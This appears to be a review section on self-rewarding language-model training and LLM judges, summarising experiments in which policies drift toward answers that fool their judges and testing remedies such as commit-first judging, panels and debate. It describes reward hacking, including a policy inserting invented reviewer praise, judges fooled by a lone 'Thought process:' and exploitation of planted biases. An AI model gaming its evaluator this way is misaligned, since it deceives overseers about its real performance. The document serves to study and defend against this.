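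The extra training brought no benefit on new problems. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark scored by tests, the combined version solved 77.1% at the first attempt, and the simpler one solved 79.6%, the same as before training. The gap is about four problems, and each version had only one run, so it may be noise. But the combined version's success on its training problems kept rising while its ability to repair programs did not improve.

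### A live judge and a frozen copy

The argument and the reply both imply that a judge that changes with the policy will behave differently from a frozen copy. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) compared the two in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, using Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on GSM8K. The reward for a solution was the judge's log-probability of replying "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. The judge was the current policy in the live version and a copy from the start of training in the frozen version.

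The two versions performed about equally well. With the live judge, accuracy against the answer key rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the answer key itself. The policy's progress evidently neither helped nor harmed the judge much. Two frozen judges from other model families did worse, with accuracy peaking and then declining. In this experiment, a shared judge was safer than some independent ones.

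When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the live judge's reward kept increasing, and the solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct. Averaging the live judge's reward with those of three frozen models did not prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the true answer on 1% of prompts largely did. Rentschler and Roberts describe the long run only for the live judge and the mixed panel, so it is unknown whether a frozen copy would have failed sooner, later or not at all.

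Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, report one of the most favorable results for self-judging, but their judge was also a frozen copy of the original model. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, while a program checked which solutions were correct. They tried four sets of instructions for the judge. With the three less explicit sets, the policy learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its true performance suffered. With the most explicit set, training matched a run that used the program as judge, and both runs improved by about 20% over the starting model.

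The comparison shows that better instructions can help a judge catch some errors it would otherwise miss. But the result depends on outside evidence more than it appears to, because the researchers were able to refine the instructions to reduce false positives only by having a way to check Countdown solutions. Someone working on essays would have no such check, and so would not know which instructions were safe.

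In a second experiment, the model generated and solved its own calculus problems, and the frozen copy marked the solutions. The model reached 43% on a qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, which the paper reports as an 8% improvement. Simonds and colleagues checked the final answers by hand. The gain is encouraging, though the exam has only 20 problems. On a simpler set of integrals, the false-positive rate was about 10% and rose slowly as accuracy improved. This could be an early sign of drift, or the policy could have stopped making the mistakes that were easiest to spot.

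When GPT-4o, a stronger judge, marked the answers, the wording of the judge's instructions made much less difference, and a different seven-billion-parameter model improved from 50% to 67% on the same exam. Simonds and colleagues hope that judges will become reliable faster than policies become able to exploit them, but acknowledge that nobody knows whether this will happen.

### Games that degenerate

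Self-play can also go wrong when one side writes the instructions. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted one model to act as both a Challenger, which writes instructions, and a Solver, which answers them. A separate reward model scores the answers. The Solver is trained to raise this score and the Challenger to lower it, so the instructions should become harder as the answers improve.

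In some experiments, the game instead turned into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most instructions in Python code, whether or not that was helpful. The researchers then added a quality score to both players' rewards. A frozen copy of the starting model awards up to seven points for qualities such as a clear instruction and a useful answer. Both players now gain from sensible exchanges, so the game is no longer purely competitive. The researchers report that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely".

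The published results only modestly support the quality score. GPT-4o compared each trained model with its starting model on AlpacaEval, where an unimproved model would win about a third of the time and tie another third. The model trained by self-play won 40.6% of the time with the quality score and 40.1% without it. When the starting model had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning, the win rates were 43.1% with the score and 40.0% without it.

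These runs used a newer reward model than the one that had rewarded Python. Kuba and colleagues say that higher scores from the older model had not led to better AlpacaEval results with any method, and that the newer one was very reliable. The reported results show no collapse with the newer model, even without the quality score. Replacing the faulty reward model may therefore have done more to prevent collapse than changing the game.

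### Does repeated training amplify a trait?

The correlated-errors argument rests on the fear that any small tendency will keep growing once a model learns from its own output. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, using traits such as superstitious optimism, a mystical tone and contempt for humanity. They gave a model a trait, then repeatedly trained models on text from their predecessors. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait.

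When each new model started from the original weights and learned only to copy its predecessor's text, the trait usually persisted or faded. With training on free-form documents, it grew substantially in 12 of 270 runs. Growth was sensitive to small changes. In one chat experiment, the trait grew with 24 starting examples but decayed with 26, and ten repetitions of a run that had shown growth, each with a new random seed, all failed to reproduce it.

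For preference training, Roe and colleagues used DPO to favor the latest model's answers over the original model's, and continued from the latest weights in each cycle. Traits now grew reliably across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original weights. This fits the earlier point about resetting the reference policy, because DPO penalizes distance from the model that begins each cycle.

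The experiment had no judge, because the researchers fixed in advance which answer would win. It therefore resembles a self-rewarding model whose judge always picks the answers that show the model's newest habits, which is the worst case in the correlated-errors argument. Traits grew in the experiment when training continued from the latest weights, as it did in both Yuan and colleagues' work and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. But the judges in those two papers compared answers from the same model, so a habit could grow only if the judge favored the answers that showed it most.

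GPT-4o-mini usually still rated the amplified models' answers as coherent, even though some had become strings of short, repetitive phrases, with a drastically lower average sentence length.

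## Self-judged mathematics with a hidden answer key

Self-rewarding models usually train on open-ended requests, where it is hard to know how many rewarded answers are bad. In mathematics, a researcher can hide an answer key from the policy and the judge and use it later to check every answer. Zhou did this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Qwen3 models answered grade-school problems from GSM8K, judged their own answers and trained on the verdicts. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%.

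### How the models trained on their own verdicts

Each iteration uses 128 problems from GSM8K's training set:

1. The policy samples four answers to each problem.
2. The judge reads the problem with one answer at a time and scores the answer's correctness from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
3. If the judge has accepted one answer to a problem and rejected another, the two form a pair.
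4. The policy trains on the pairs with DPO.

DPO compares the policy π with the reference policy μ. For an accepted answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimizes

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/μ(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/μ(y⁻))])

Each logarithm measures how much more probable an answer has become than it was under μ. The loss falls as the accepted answer's logarithm increases relative to the rejected answer's, but further increases reduce the loss less once the gap is large. With a higher β, this happens at a smaller gap, which keeps the policy closer to μ. Zhou set this constant to 0.1. The formula doesn't measure correctness, so if the judge accepted a wrong answer and rejected a right one, DPO makes the wrong answer more probable relative to the right one.

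A problem yields no preference pair if all four answers get the same verdict. The expected number of problems with mixed verdicts is at most about 93 of 128 at an acceptance rate of 72%, and at most about 28 at 94%. There are therefore fewer pairs to train on as the judge comes to accept nearly everything, and it took only a small number of problems to reach that point.

To measure accuracy, Zhou ran the models on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. A program extracted each final answer and checked whether it exactly matched the key, which never appeared in a prompt or influenced training.

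Zhou trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original model unchanged. The judge could have used the adapter and changed along with the policy, or run without it and stayed fixed. In describing the training settings, Zhou calls it a self-judge but doesn't specify which. Drift also occurred with a judge that was known to be fixed. In another version, a Qwen policy trained against a separate, frozen Llama judge, and acceptance still ended about 40 percentage points above accuracy.

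### How wide the gap can get

Write a for the policy's accuracy, FPR for the false-positive rate and FNR for the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

acceptance = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)·FPR

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap between acceptance and accuracy:

gap = (1 − a)·FPR − a·FNR

The gap is widest when the judge accepts every answer (FPR = 1 and FNR = 0), so it can never exceed 1 − a.

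In Zhou's main experiment, a was about 0.20, so the gap could be at most 0.80. It grew from 0.52 to 0.74. By the end, the judge must have accepted at least 92.5% of the wrong answers (0.74/0.80), and more if it rejected any correct ones. Zhou reports that the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers then differed by only 0.06, which means it accepted about 99% of the correct answers and 93% of the wrong ones.

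Larger models showed the same pattern on a slightly easier set of 128 test problems:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Acceptance after | Gap after | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

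The 8B judge was the strictest of the four at the start, accepting 44% of wrong answers while the others accepted 61% to 67%. After training, its gap was the closest to the maximum, so its initial strictness gave no lasting protection.

The bound follows from the definitions, so no experiment could violate it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Experiments can only show how close training pushes the gap to the bound. The bound explains why a policy with high accuracy shows little gap. At 95% accuracy, even a judge that accepted every answer would be only five points too generous. A small gap at high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the judge is sound, and the gap can widen later, because the bound rises whenever accuracy falls. In the long self-judged run by Rentschler and Roberts, accuracy above 90% kept the gap below ten points until accuracy collapsed and the gap widened.

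### Training on the key instead

The policy might not have improved even with a perfect judge, so flat accuracy alone does not show that the judge limited it. In Zhou's control, where the hidden key supplied the reward, accuracy rose by just 0.03. This supports Zhou's claim that the rise in acceptance came from optimizing against the judge and not from DPO itself, and it also shows that the recipe had little accuracy to gain. The damage in the main run was mostly that an update with no accuracy gain looked like a large improvement.

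The answer format explains much of this. Zhou's policy had its usual reasoning switched off and had to return only a final answer and a "trace" of its working, in a fixed data format. If it filled in the fields in that order, it wrote the working after the answer and could only use it to justify that answer. The same 4B model solved 93% of the problems when it could reason first. Training under these conditions could make the policy more persuasive but barely more accurate.

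Rentschler and Roberts's policy could write up to 512 tokens of working before its answer, and it tripled its accuracy before anything went wrong. Plausibly, the two results show that a flawed judge's reward works about as well as an answer key while training can still bring out ability the policy already has, and that exploitation of the judge's errors takes over once those gains run out. Neither experiment tested this directly, and the models and training methods also differed.

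### Frozen judges and written-out solutions

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, removed two of the doubts about Zhou's setup by using separate, frozen models as judges and having the policies write out ordinary worked solutions. Wang first trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 2,000 GSM8K solutions, then ran GRPO without a KL penalty. The reward was based on how strongly a judge favored "Yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The table shows accuracy and acceptance on 200 held-out problems for some of the pairings after 150 steps.

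| Judge | Policy | Accuracy | Acceptance | Gap after | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
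| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

With the weakest judges, the policy lost nearly all its accuracy while the judge came to accept every answer. With the strongest Qwen judge, acceptance rose modestly and accuracy held steady. Within each of the three model families, the larger judge accepted fewer of the wrong answers by the end. Family also mattered, as the OLMo judge with seven billion parameters did much worse than the Qwen judge of the same size.

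The mistakes that the judge accepted were fluent and mostly ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but it added the three numbers to get 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge accepted the solution. Most of the mistaken acceptances that Wang examined involved a wrong plan, such as a missing step, and about a quarter involved an arithmetic error. The accepted wrong answers were generally shorter than the rejected ones, so padding does not explain why the judge accepted them.

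Wang also repeated the control with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained about five points of accuracy on 500 held-out problems, so it had missed some real improvement by training with a judge. The 0.5B policy gained only about two points, which could be chance. Accuracy collapsed to 2% or 9% only when a judge supplied the reward.

A developer who tracked accuracy during training could easily have missed the problem. In 11 of Wang's 12 pairings, the accuracy of the answers sampled for training rose at first, in one case from 23% to 47%. Those answers come from random sampling, which often picks a poor continuation. Wang also checked the policies' single most probable answers in four of the rising pairings, and their accuracy barely changed. Training had made the samples more like the answers the model already favored. The runs rewarded by the answer key showed the same early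 rise, so the rise is not a symptom of drift.

A judge's own skill seems to affect the speed of drift more than its lead over the policy does. Wang used pairings chosen in advance to test the view that drift speeds up when this lead is small. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, yet the 0.5B policy fooled its judge 2.6 times sooner. Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to separate the effects of skill and lead statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

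### Judges that took no part in training

Zhou then had other models mark the 4B policy's test answers, without any further training. A Llama judge accepted 48% of the wrong answers the policy gave before training on its own verdicts, and 57% of those it gave afterward. A Gemma judge's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%. Qwen3-14B, three and a half times the policy's size, accepted 77% of the wrong answers given after training. The policy had never received a verdict from these judges, so it had not just learned to exploit a weakness specific to its own weights.

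One possible safeguard is a panel that accepts an answer only if every member does. Zhou's panel of the self-judge, Llama and Gemma was barely stricter than Llama alone, and it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs.

Shared errors account for only part of this failure. If the three judges had erred independently at their actual rates, the panel in the first run would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers, because each judge was so lenient. Overlap in their errors added 8 points. Overlap mattered much more on programming problems, where individual judges were stricter. Three judges unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The policy had not trained against any judge there, so the overlap existed before any optimization.

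Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. Training a policy to satisfy several judges at once apparently produces answers that persuade judges in general. The averaged panel of Rentschler and Roberts failed in a similar way when their policy returned to templates that most of the judges endorsed.

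Wang found weaker transfer. A Llama model with three billion parameters graded wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. On answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges, Llama's false-positive rate rose above its normal level by 7% to 36% of the gap to 100%. On those that had fooled the 1.5B judge, the rate hardly rose, and for one policy it fell below normal. A weak judge may have faults that a better judge doesn't share, while an answer that fools a strong judge has to be convincing for more general reasons.

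### The argument that a panel must fail

Zhou offers a proof that this problem cannot be solved by adding judges of the same kind. Suppose that each wrong answer has a plausibility s, and that judge i accepts it with probability q_i(s), which never falls as s rises. Suppose also that, for a given s, the judges decide independently. A panel of N judges that requires unanimity then accepts the answer with probability

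q₁(s) · q₂(s) · … · q_N(s)

If the policy can find wrong answers so plausible that every q_i is close to 1, the product is also close to 1. Three judges that each accept with probability 0.8 all accept 51% of the time. At 0.99, three judges all accept 97% of the time, and ten all accept 90% of the time. Majority voting does no better, because any rule that accepts whenever all the judges do must accept at least as often as a rule that requires unanimity.

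The mathematics is simple and correct, so the dispute is over the assumptions. The proof assumes that all the judges respond to the same s and that no judge has a limit on how often it accepts wrong answers. A judge that ran a program's tests would reject most wrong programs however convincing they looked, and the product of the judges' acceptance rates could never exceed that judge's rate. The proof applies to judges that score plausibility, and whether a real panel consists of such judges is an empirical question.

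The evidence suggests that judges respond partly to a common signal. The three judges' verdicts on wrong answers had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined twelve errors that a specialized grading model had made on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria. Language model judges repeated these errors 16 times, compared with an expected 8.9. Thirteen of the repeats came from the six cases where the grading model had wrongly marked a criterion as met. With criteria like these, however, judges may agree with each other and not with the label because the label is questionable. That explanation is much less plausible on GSM8K, where the final answer is a number.

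### Solving the problem before judging

Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, so it was more than capable of checking the answers. But it seemed not to use this ability when shown an answer. When told to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers on a 128-problem sample.

Zhou explains that a false-positive rate of 71.9% is too high for a judge that solves each problem without being influenced by the policy's answer and accepts that answer only if it matches its own. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its overall error rate, which was 7%. The policy's answer must therefore have influenced the verdict.

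The remedy is a commit-first rule, which makes the judge write "My answer:" followed by its own answer before it compares the two. The judge can see the policy's answer throughout but may accept it only if it matches its own. With the same model judging the same answers, this rule cut the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished its own worked about as well, and in that version the judge accepted 97% of the correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B improved almost as much with the commit-first rule, accepting only 3.5% of wrong answers.

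The idea has a precedent in *Do Before You Judge*, in which Lin, Wei and colleagues studied 11 models on 21 tasks and found only a weak relation between how well a model did a task and how well it judged others' attempts. They attribute this mainly to the judges' sensitivity to the responses they were judging, and they improved the judging by giving each judge its own answer as a reference. The weak relation also weakens the usual defense of self-rewarding models, that a policy which answers better will judge better.

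Zhou next repeated the training with a reward based on the judge's independent solution. Over three runs, this reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With the ordinary judge, the false-positive rate on the same problems rose from 65% to 89%. Accuracy still didn't improve. This is a good result for preventing drift, but the setting was very favorable: the judge could reason and the policy could not, so the judge was in effect writing an answer key that was 93% accurate.

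The judge's own answers are less reliable on problems at the limit of the policy's ability. On programming problems, Zhou had the judge choose the best of 16 programs and measured how far its acceptance rate exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. When an 8B judge committed to its own solution first, this gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227. For a 1.7B judge, which could not solve most of the problems, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637. Programs also rarely match word for word, so the judge has to decide whether two solutions are equivalent, and a solution that only looks correct can again sway it.

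The judge's errors must also be independent of the policy's. A judge that shares the policy's misconceptions may commit to the same wrong answer and accept it. Majority voting has this problem because it treats the most common answer among the policy's own samples as the key, so errors that the samples share go uncorrected. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes a run in which the majority-vote reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. In another run, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. Zhou's verifier, by contrast, is a capable solver separate from the policy, and the result depends on it remaining so.

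Where possible, a fixed rule should also do the final comparison. A program that compares two numbers would not accept an empty response as correct, but a judge model can, even when it has the answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that receive the correct reference answer and only check whether a response agrees with it. Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, accepted the words "Thought process:" as a correct response to about two thirds of questions from a general-knowledge set. GPT-4o accepted them for 29%, and on other benchmarks it accepted a lone colon up to 35% of the time. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run collapsed and the policy produced little except such openings. They largely fixed it by training judges on 20,000 examples of empty openings marked as wrong. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt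 also helped substantially.

### Runs in which the judge held

Zhou suppressed reasoning to keep accuracy low. Without that restriction, the main experiment could have shown little drift, because a 4B policy that solves 93% of the problems leaves room for a gap of only 0.07. Developers would not normally disable reasoning when training a mathematics model, so the 0.74 gap does not predict the result of ordinary GSM8K training. The experiment is more relevant to problems that the policy usually gets wrong even at its best. Natural reasoning did not remove the judge's errors on such problems. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs with its full reasoning, most of its valid programs were wrong, and it accepted about 45% of the wrong ones.

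Drift was also less certain with another model. Zhou ran the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, changing only the random seed, so every run began with the same judge errors. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. Outputs also grew longer in these runs, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to over 40%. In the other two runs, acceptance fell slightly and the false-positive rate did not rise.

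These runs complicate the evidence for the remedy. None of the three Gemma runs rewarded by an independent solver drifted, but one used a seed that had not drifted with the ordinary judge either. If each run had a 60% chance of drifting, all three would avoid it by luck about 6% of the time. The solver's false-positive rate of around 0.5% is more convincing, because it left the policy little to exploit.

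Although Zhou's subtitle includes the words "self-play", the judge scores each answer separately, based only on the problem and the answer. Pairs are formed afterward from the policy's own samples. A persuasive mistake therefore earns the same reward whatever else the policy writes, so drift does not require a moving opponent. The acceptance rate is also free to rise, whereas a win rate fixed at one half would conceal the drift. But the rise is misleading because it looks like progress. Experiments with pairwise verdicts would be needed to test whether comparing two solutions side by side helps the judge notice a mistake.

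### Planted biases that the policy did not find

Two of the five runs were clean, so it is unclear what determines whether a policy exploits an error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies this question by adding known errors to a judge. Its environment, CHERRL, gives each answer the ordinary score from a Qwen3.5-27B judge, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. The ordinary score stands in for true quality, so the outside check is another language model verdict rather than an answer key.

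The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and on HealthBench. They planted four biases, one at a time, in favor of particular words, a blessing-like tone, self-praise or a rigid format. Six of the eight combinations of bias and task set led to exploitation. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the favored feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means it was more common in successful ones.

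| Tasks | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | Did not begin |
| HealthBench | Format | – | Did not begin |

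Biases tended to take hold sooner when the feature already appeared in good answers. Training for quality then makes the feature more common, so more answers receive the bonus. When a feature appears mostly in bad answers, the bonus must first outweigh their lower ordinary score. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on six cases, and the starting step for the format bias ranges from 301 to 443 depending on the threshold.

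For the two combinations without exploitation, Wang and colleagues suggest that the feature was too rare on those tasks for the policy to come across it, and that longer training might have changed this. This fits the multiplicative update, since an answer that is never sampled cannot gain from the judge's error. It may also explain why Zhou's policy found its judge's errors so quickly. Four out of five answers were wrong and the judge accepted most wrong answers from the start, so the errors were already common in the policy's samples.

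Once the policy had found a bias, the bias spread more slowly if the feature was hard to imitate. When asked directly to show each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded at least 95% of the time for words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% of the time for the format. On VerInstruct, the format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, and changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made little difference. The other exploited features spread by at least 40 percentage points in 100 steps.

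The harm to the policy also varied by bias. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. With the biases toward particular words and tone, the score still rose slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2, while the policy received the bonus.

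## Pairwise comparison and debate under a frozen judge

Zhou's judge read one answer at a time, which left open whether a second text would help it notice mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of second text with a frozen judge. One was another solution from the same policy, as in self-play preference optimization. The other was a critique of the solution, written by a copy of the policy that is rewarded when the solution loses. Compared with having no second text, the policy exploited the judge faster with the rival solution and more slowly with the critique.

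### The baseline with a single solution

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the reward. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on a private set of competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved about 66% of the problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it, so a weaker model judged a stronger one for most of the training.

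The policy reasons in private and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The judge reads the problem and the solution, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The share of favorable votes is the reward. A program also checks the final answer against a key, but training does not use the result.

The reward kept rising, but accuracy on held-out problems peaked and then fell. The policy had learned to insert passages that impersonated the judge or a reviewer. These appeared about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

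One published example shows how this worked. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile in order, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The policy's solution counted 2⁷ = 128 orders by allowing any subset of letters 1 to 7 to remain and always placing letter 9 first. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the others are typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the correct total is 704.

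The solution then added invented reviews, in which an opponent "can't find flaws" and a judge praises the logic. The real judge accepted the answer. Its evaluation put letter 9 last in the typing order, although the solution had put it first, so the judge had evidently not followed the argument closely.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in how well the judge's verdicts track correctness. They measure this with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

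MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) changes more than accuracy does when most answers are correct. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge's acceptance rate rises from 95% to 98% for correct answers and from 40% to 80% for wrong ones. Its overall acceptance rate rises from 79% to 93%. Its accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, while the MCC falls from 0.61 to 0.32.

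For a policy with accuracy a whose answers the judge accepts at an overall rate p, the formula can also be written as

MCC = (1 − FNR − FPR) · √(a(1 − a) / (p(1 − p)))

where FPR and FNR are the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. By this measure, Zhou's judge ended at about 0.1. The formula also shows a weakness of the coefficient, which is that it depends on the policy's accuracy as well as on the judge's error rates. A change in the MCC therefore doesn't always mean that the judge has become easier or harder to fool.

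### Two solutions from the same policy

The DeepMind experiment closest to self-play preference optimization is the pairwise test, which appears in an appendix on techniques that failed. The judge reads two solutions from separate attempts by the current policy and picks one as better. That solution earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. This is much like one round of SPPO with two answers per prompt, except that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm replaces the multiplicative update. Kenton and colleagues hoped that showing the judge a correct solution alongside a wrong one would keep the wrong one from convincing it.

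The policy exploited the judge faster than it did in the baseline. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the pairwise format trains the policy toward the judge's preferences more efficiently, but that those preferences depend on factors other than correctness.

This experiment was preliminary. The researchers held out no problems from training and compared the result only with a baseline trained the same way. They used seven votes instead of eight to equalize the number of judgments. They did not analyze the solutions in detail, so it is unknown whether the policy relied on impersonation again or found something that works only in comparisons.

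One likely reason for the faster exploitation is that the judge has to pick a winner even when both solutions are right or both are wrong. If a policy is right 70% of the time and its two attempts are independent, both are right in 49% of pairs, both are wrong in 9%, and only one is right in 42%. Real attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so pairs with only one right solution are even rarer. When both are right or both are wrong, the reward goes to whichever solution the judge prefers on grounds other than correctness. When solutions are graded singly, two correct attempts that each get every vote earn the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from their difference in style.

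A forced choice also maintains optimization pressure once the judge accepts nearly everything, much as a moving opponent did on the logistic curve in the worked example. Kenton and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to give no reward when the two final answers agree, which would not require an answer key.

The average pairwise reward is always one half, like a self-play win rate, so a developer without an answer key could not have used it to detect the problem. In the baseline, the reward did rise, but the rise was misleading.

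The experiment can't show whether the moving opponent caused the faster exploitation, because the two versions differ both in whether the judge compares solutions and in whether an opponent is present. A control run against stored solutions from the starting model would separate these effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

Reading two texts side by side can help a judge when exactly one of them is right. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judge could read only in quotations. The judge was right 68% of the time when a model argued for one answer alone, 72% when its separate verdicts on the cases for two rival answers were combined, and 75% when it read both cases together. One of the two answers was always correct. The models had been trained only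 to argue alone, so they had not had a chance to exploit the side-by-side format.

Evidence from open-ended tasks suggests that whether a judge reasons before its verdict can matter more than whether it compares answers or reads them singly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a policy trained with a non-reasoning pairwise judge showed severe reward hacking. A policy trained with a reasoning pairwise judge scored well with a separate "gold-standard" judge by learning to write adversarial outputs. The same pattern had appeared with judges that read single answers. The pairwise version also took about six times as long to train.

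### A critic instead of a rival

In debate, the opponent reads the solution and attacks it. Kenton and colleagues trained one policy to both write solutions and critique them, with a different prompt for each role. The critic reads the problem and the solution, but not the solver's private reasoning, and writes a short critique. The judge reads everything and votes on whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. Both roles update the same weights.

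After training, developers would keep only the solver's first response. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney. The critic may even lie, as long as its pressure leads the solver to give correct answers.

This changes what a copy of the policy can gain from a judge's error. In a pairwise comparison, two solutions that exploit the same error tie, and neither side benefits from exposing it. In debate, the critic benefits whenever it can get the judge to see the error. If J(y, c) is the probability that the judge accepts solution y after reading critique c, the solver is trained toward

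max over y of [min over c of J(y, c)]

which is the acceptance rate of the solution that best survives its most damaging critique.

Debate helps only if criticism lowers the judge's acceptance rate more for wrong answers than for correct ones. Suppose that without a critic the judge accepts a correct answer C 80% of the time and a persuasive wrong answer X 90% of the time, so training favors X. If the best critique lowers these rates to 70% for C and 40% for X, training favors C. But if the critic merely sounds confident and lowers both rates by 30 points, X still leads by 60% to 50%. A lower reward for the solver does not by itself show that criticism is affecting wrong answers more.

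In the DeepMind experiment, it apparently did happen. The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reading a single solution | 3 | 72.6 |
| Judge reading a solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7 |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, while the baseline's declined after peaking. The judge's MCC also remained stable for much longer with debate. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that levels off is safer than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

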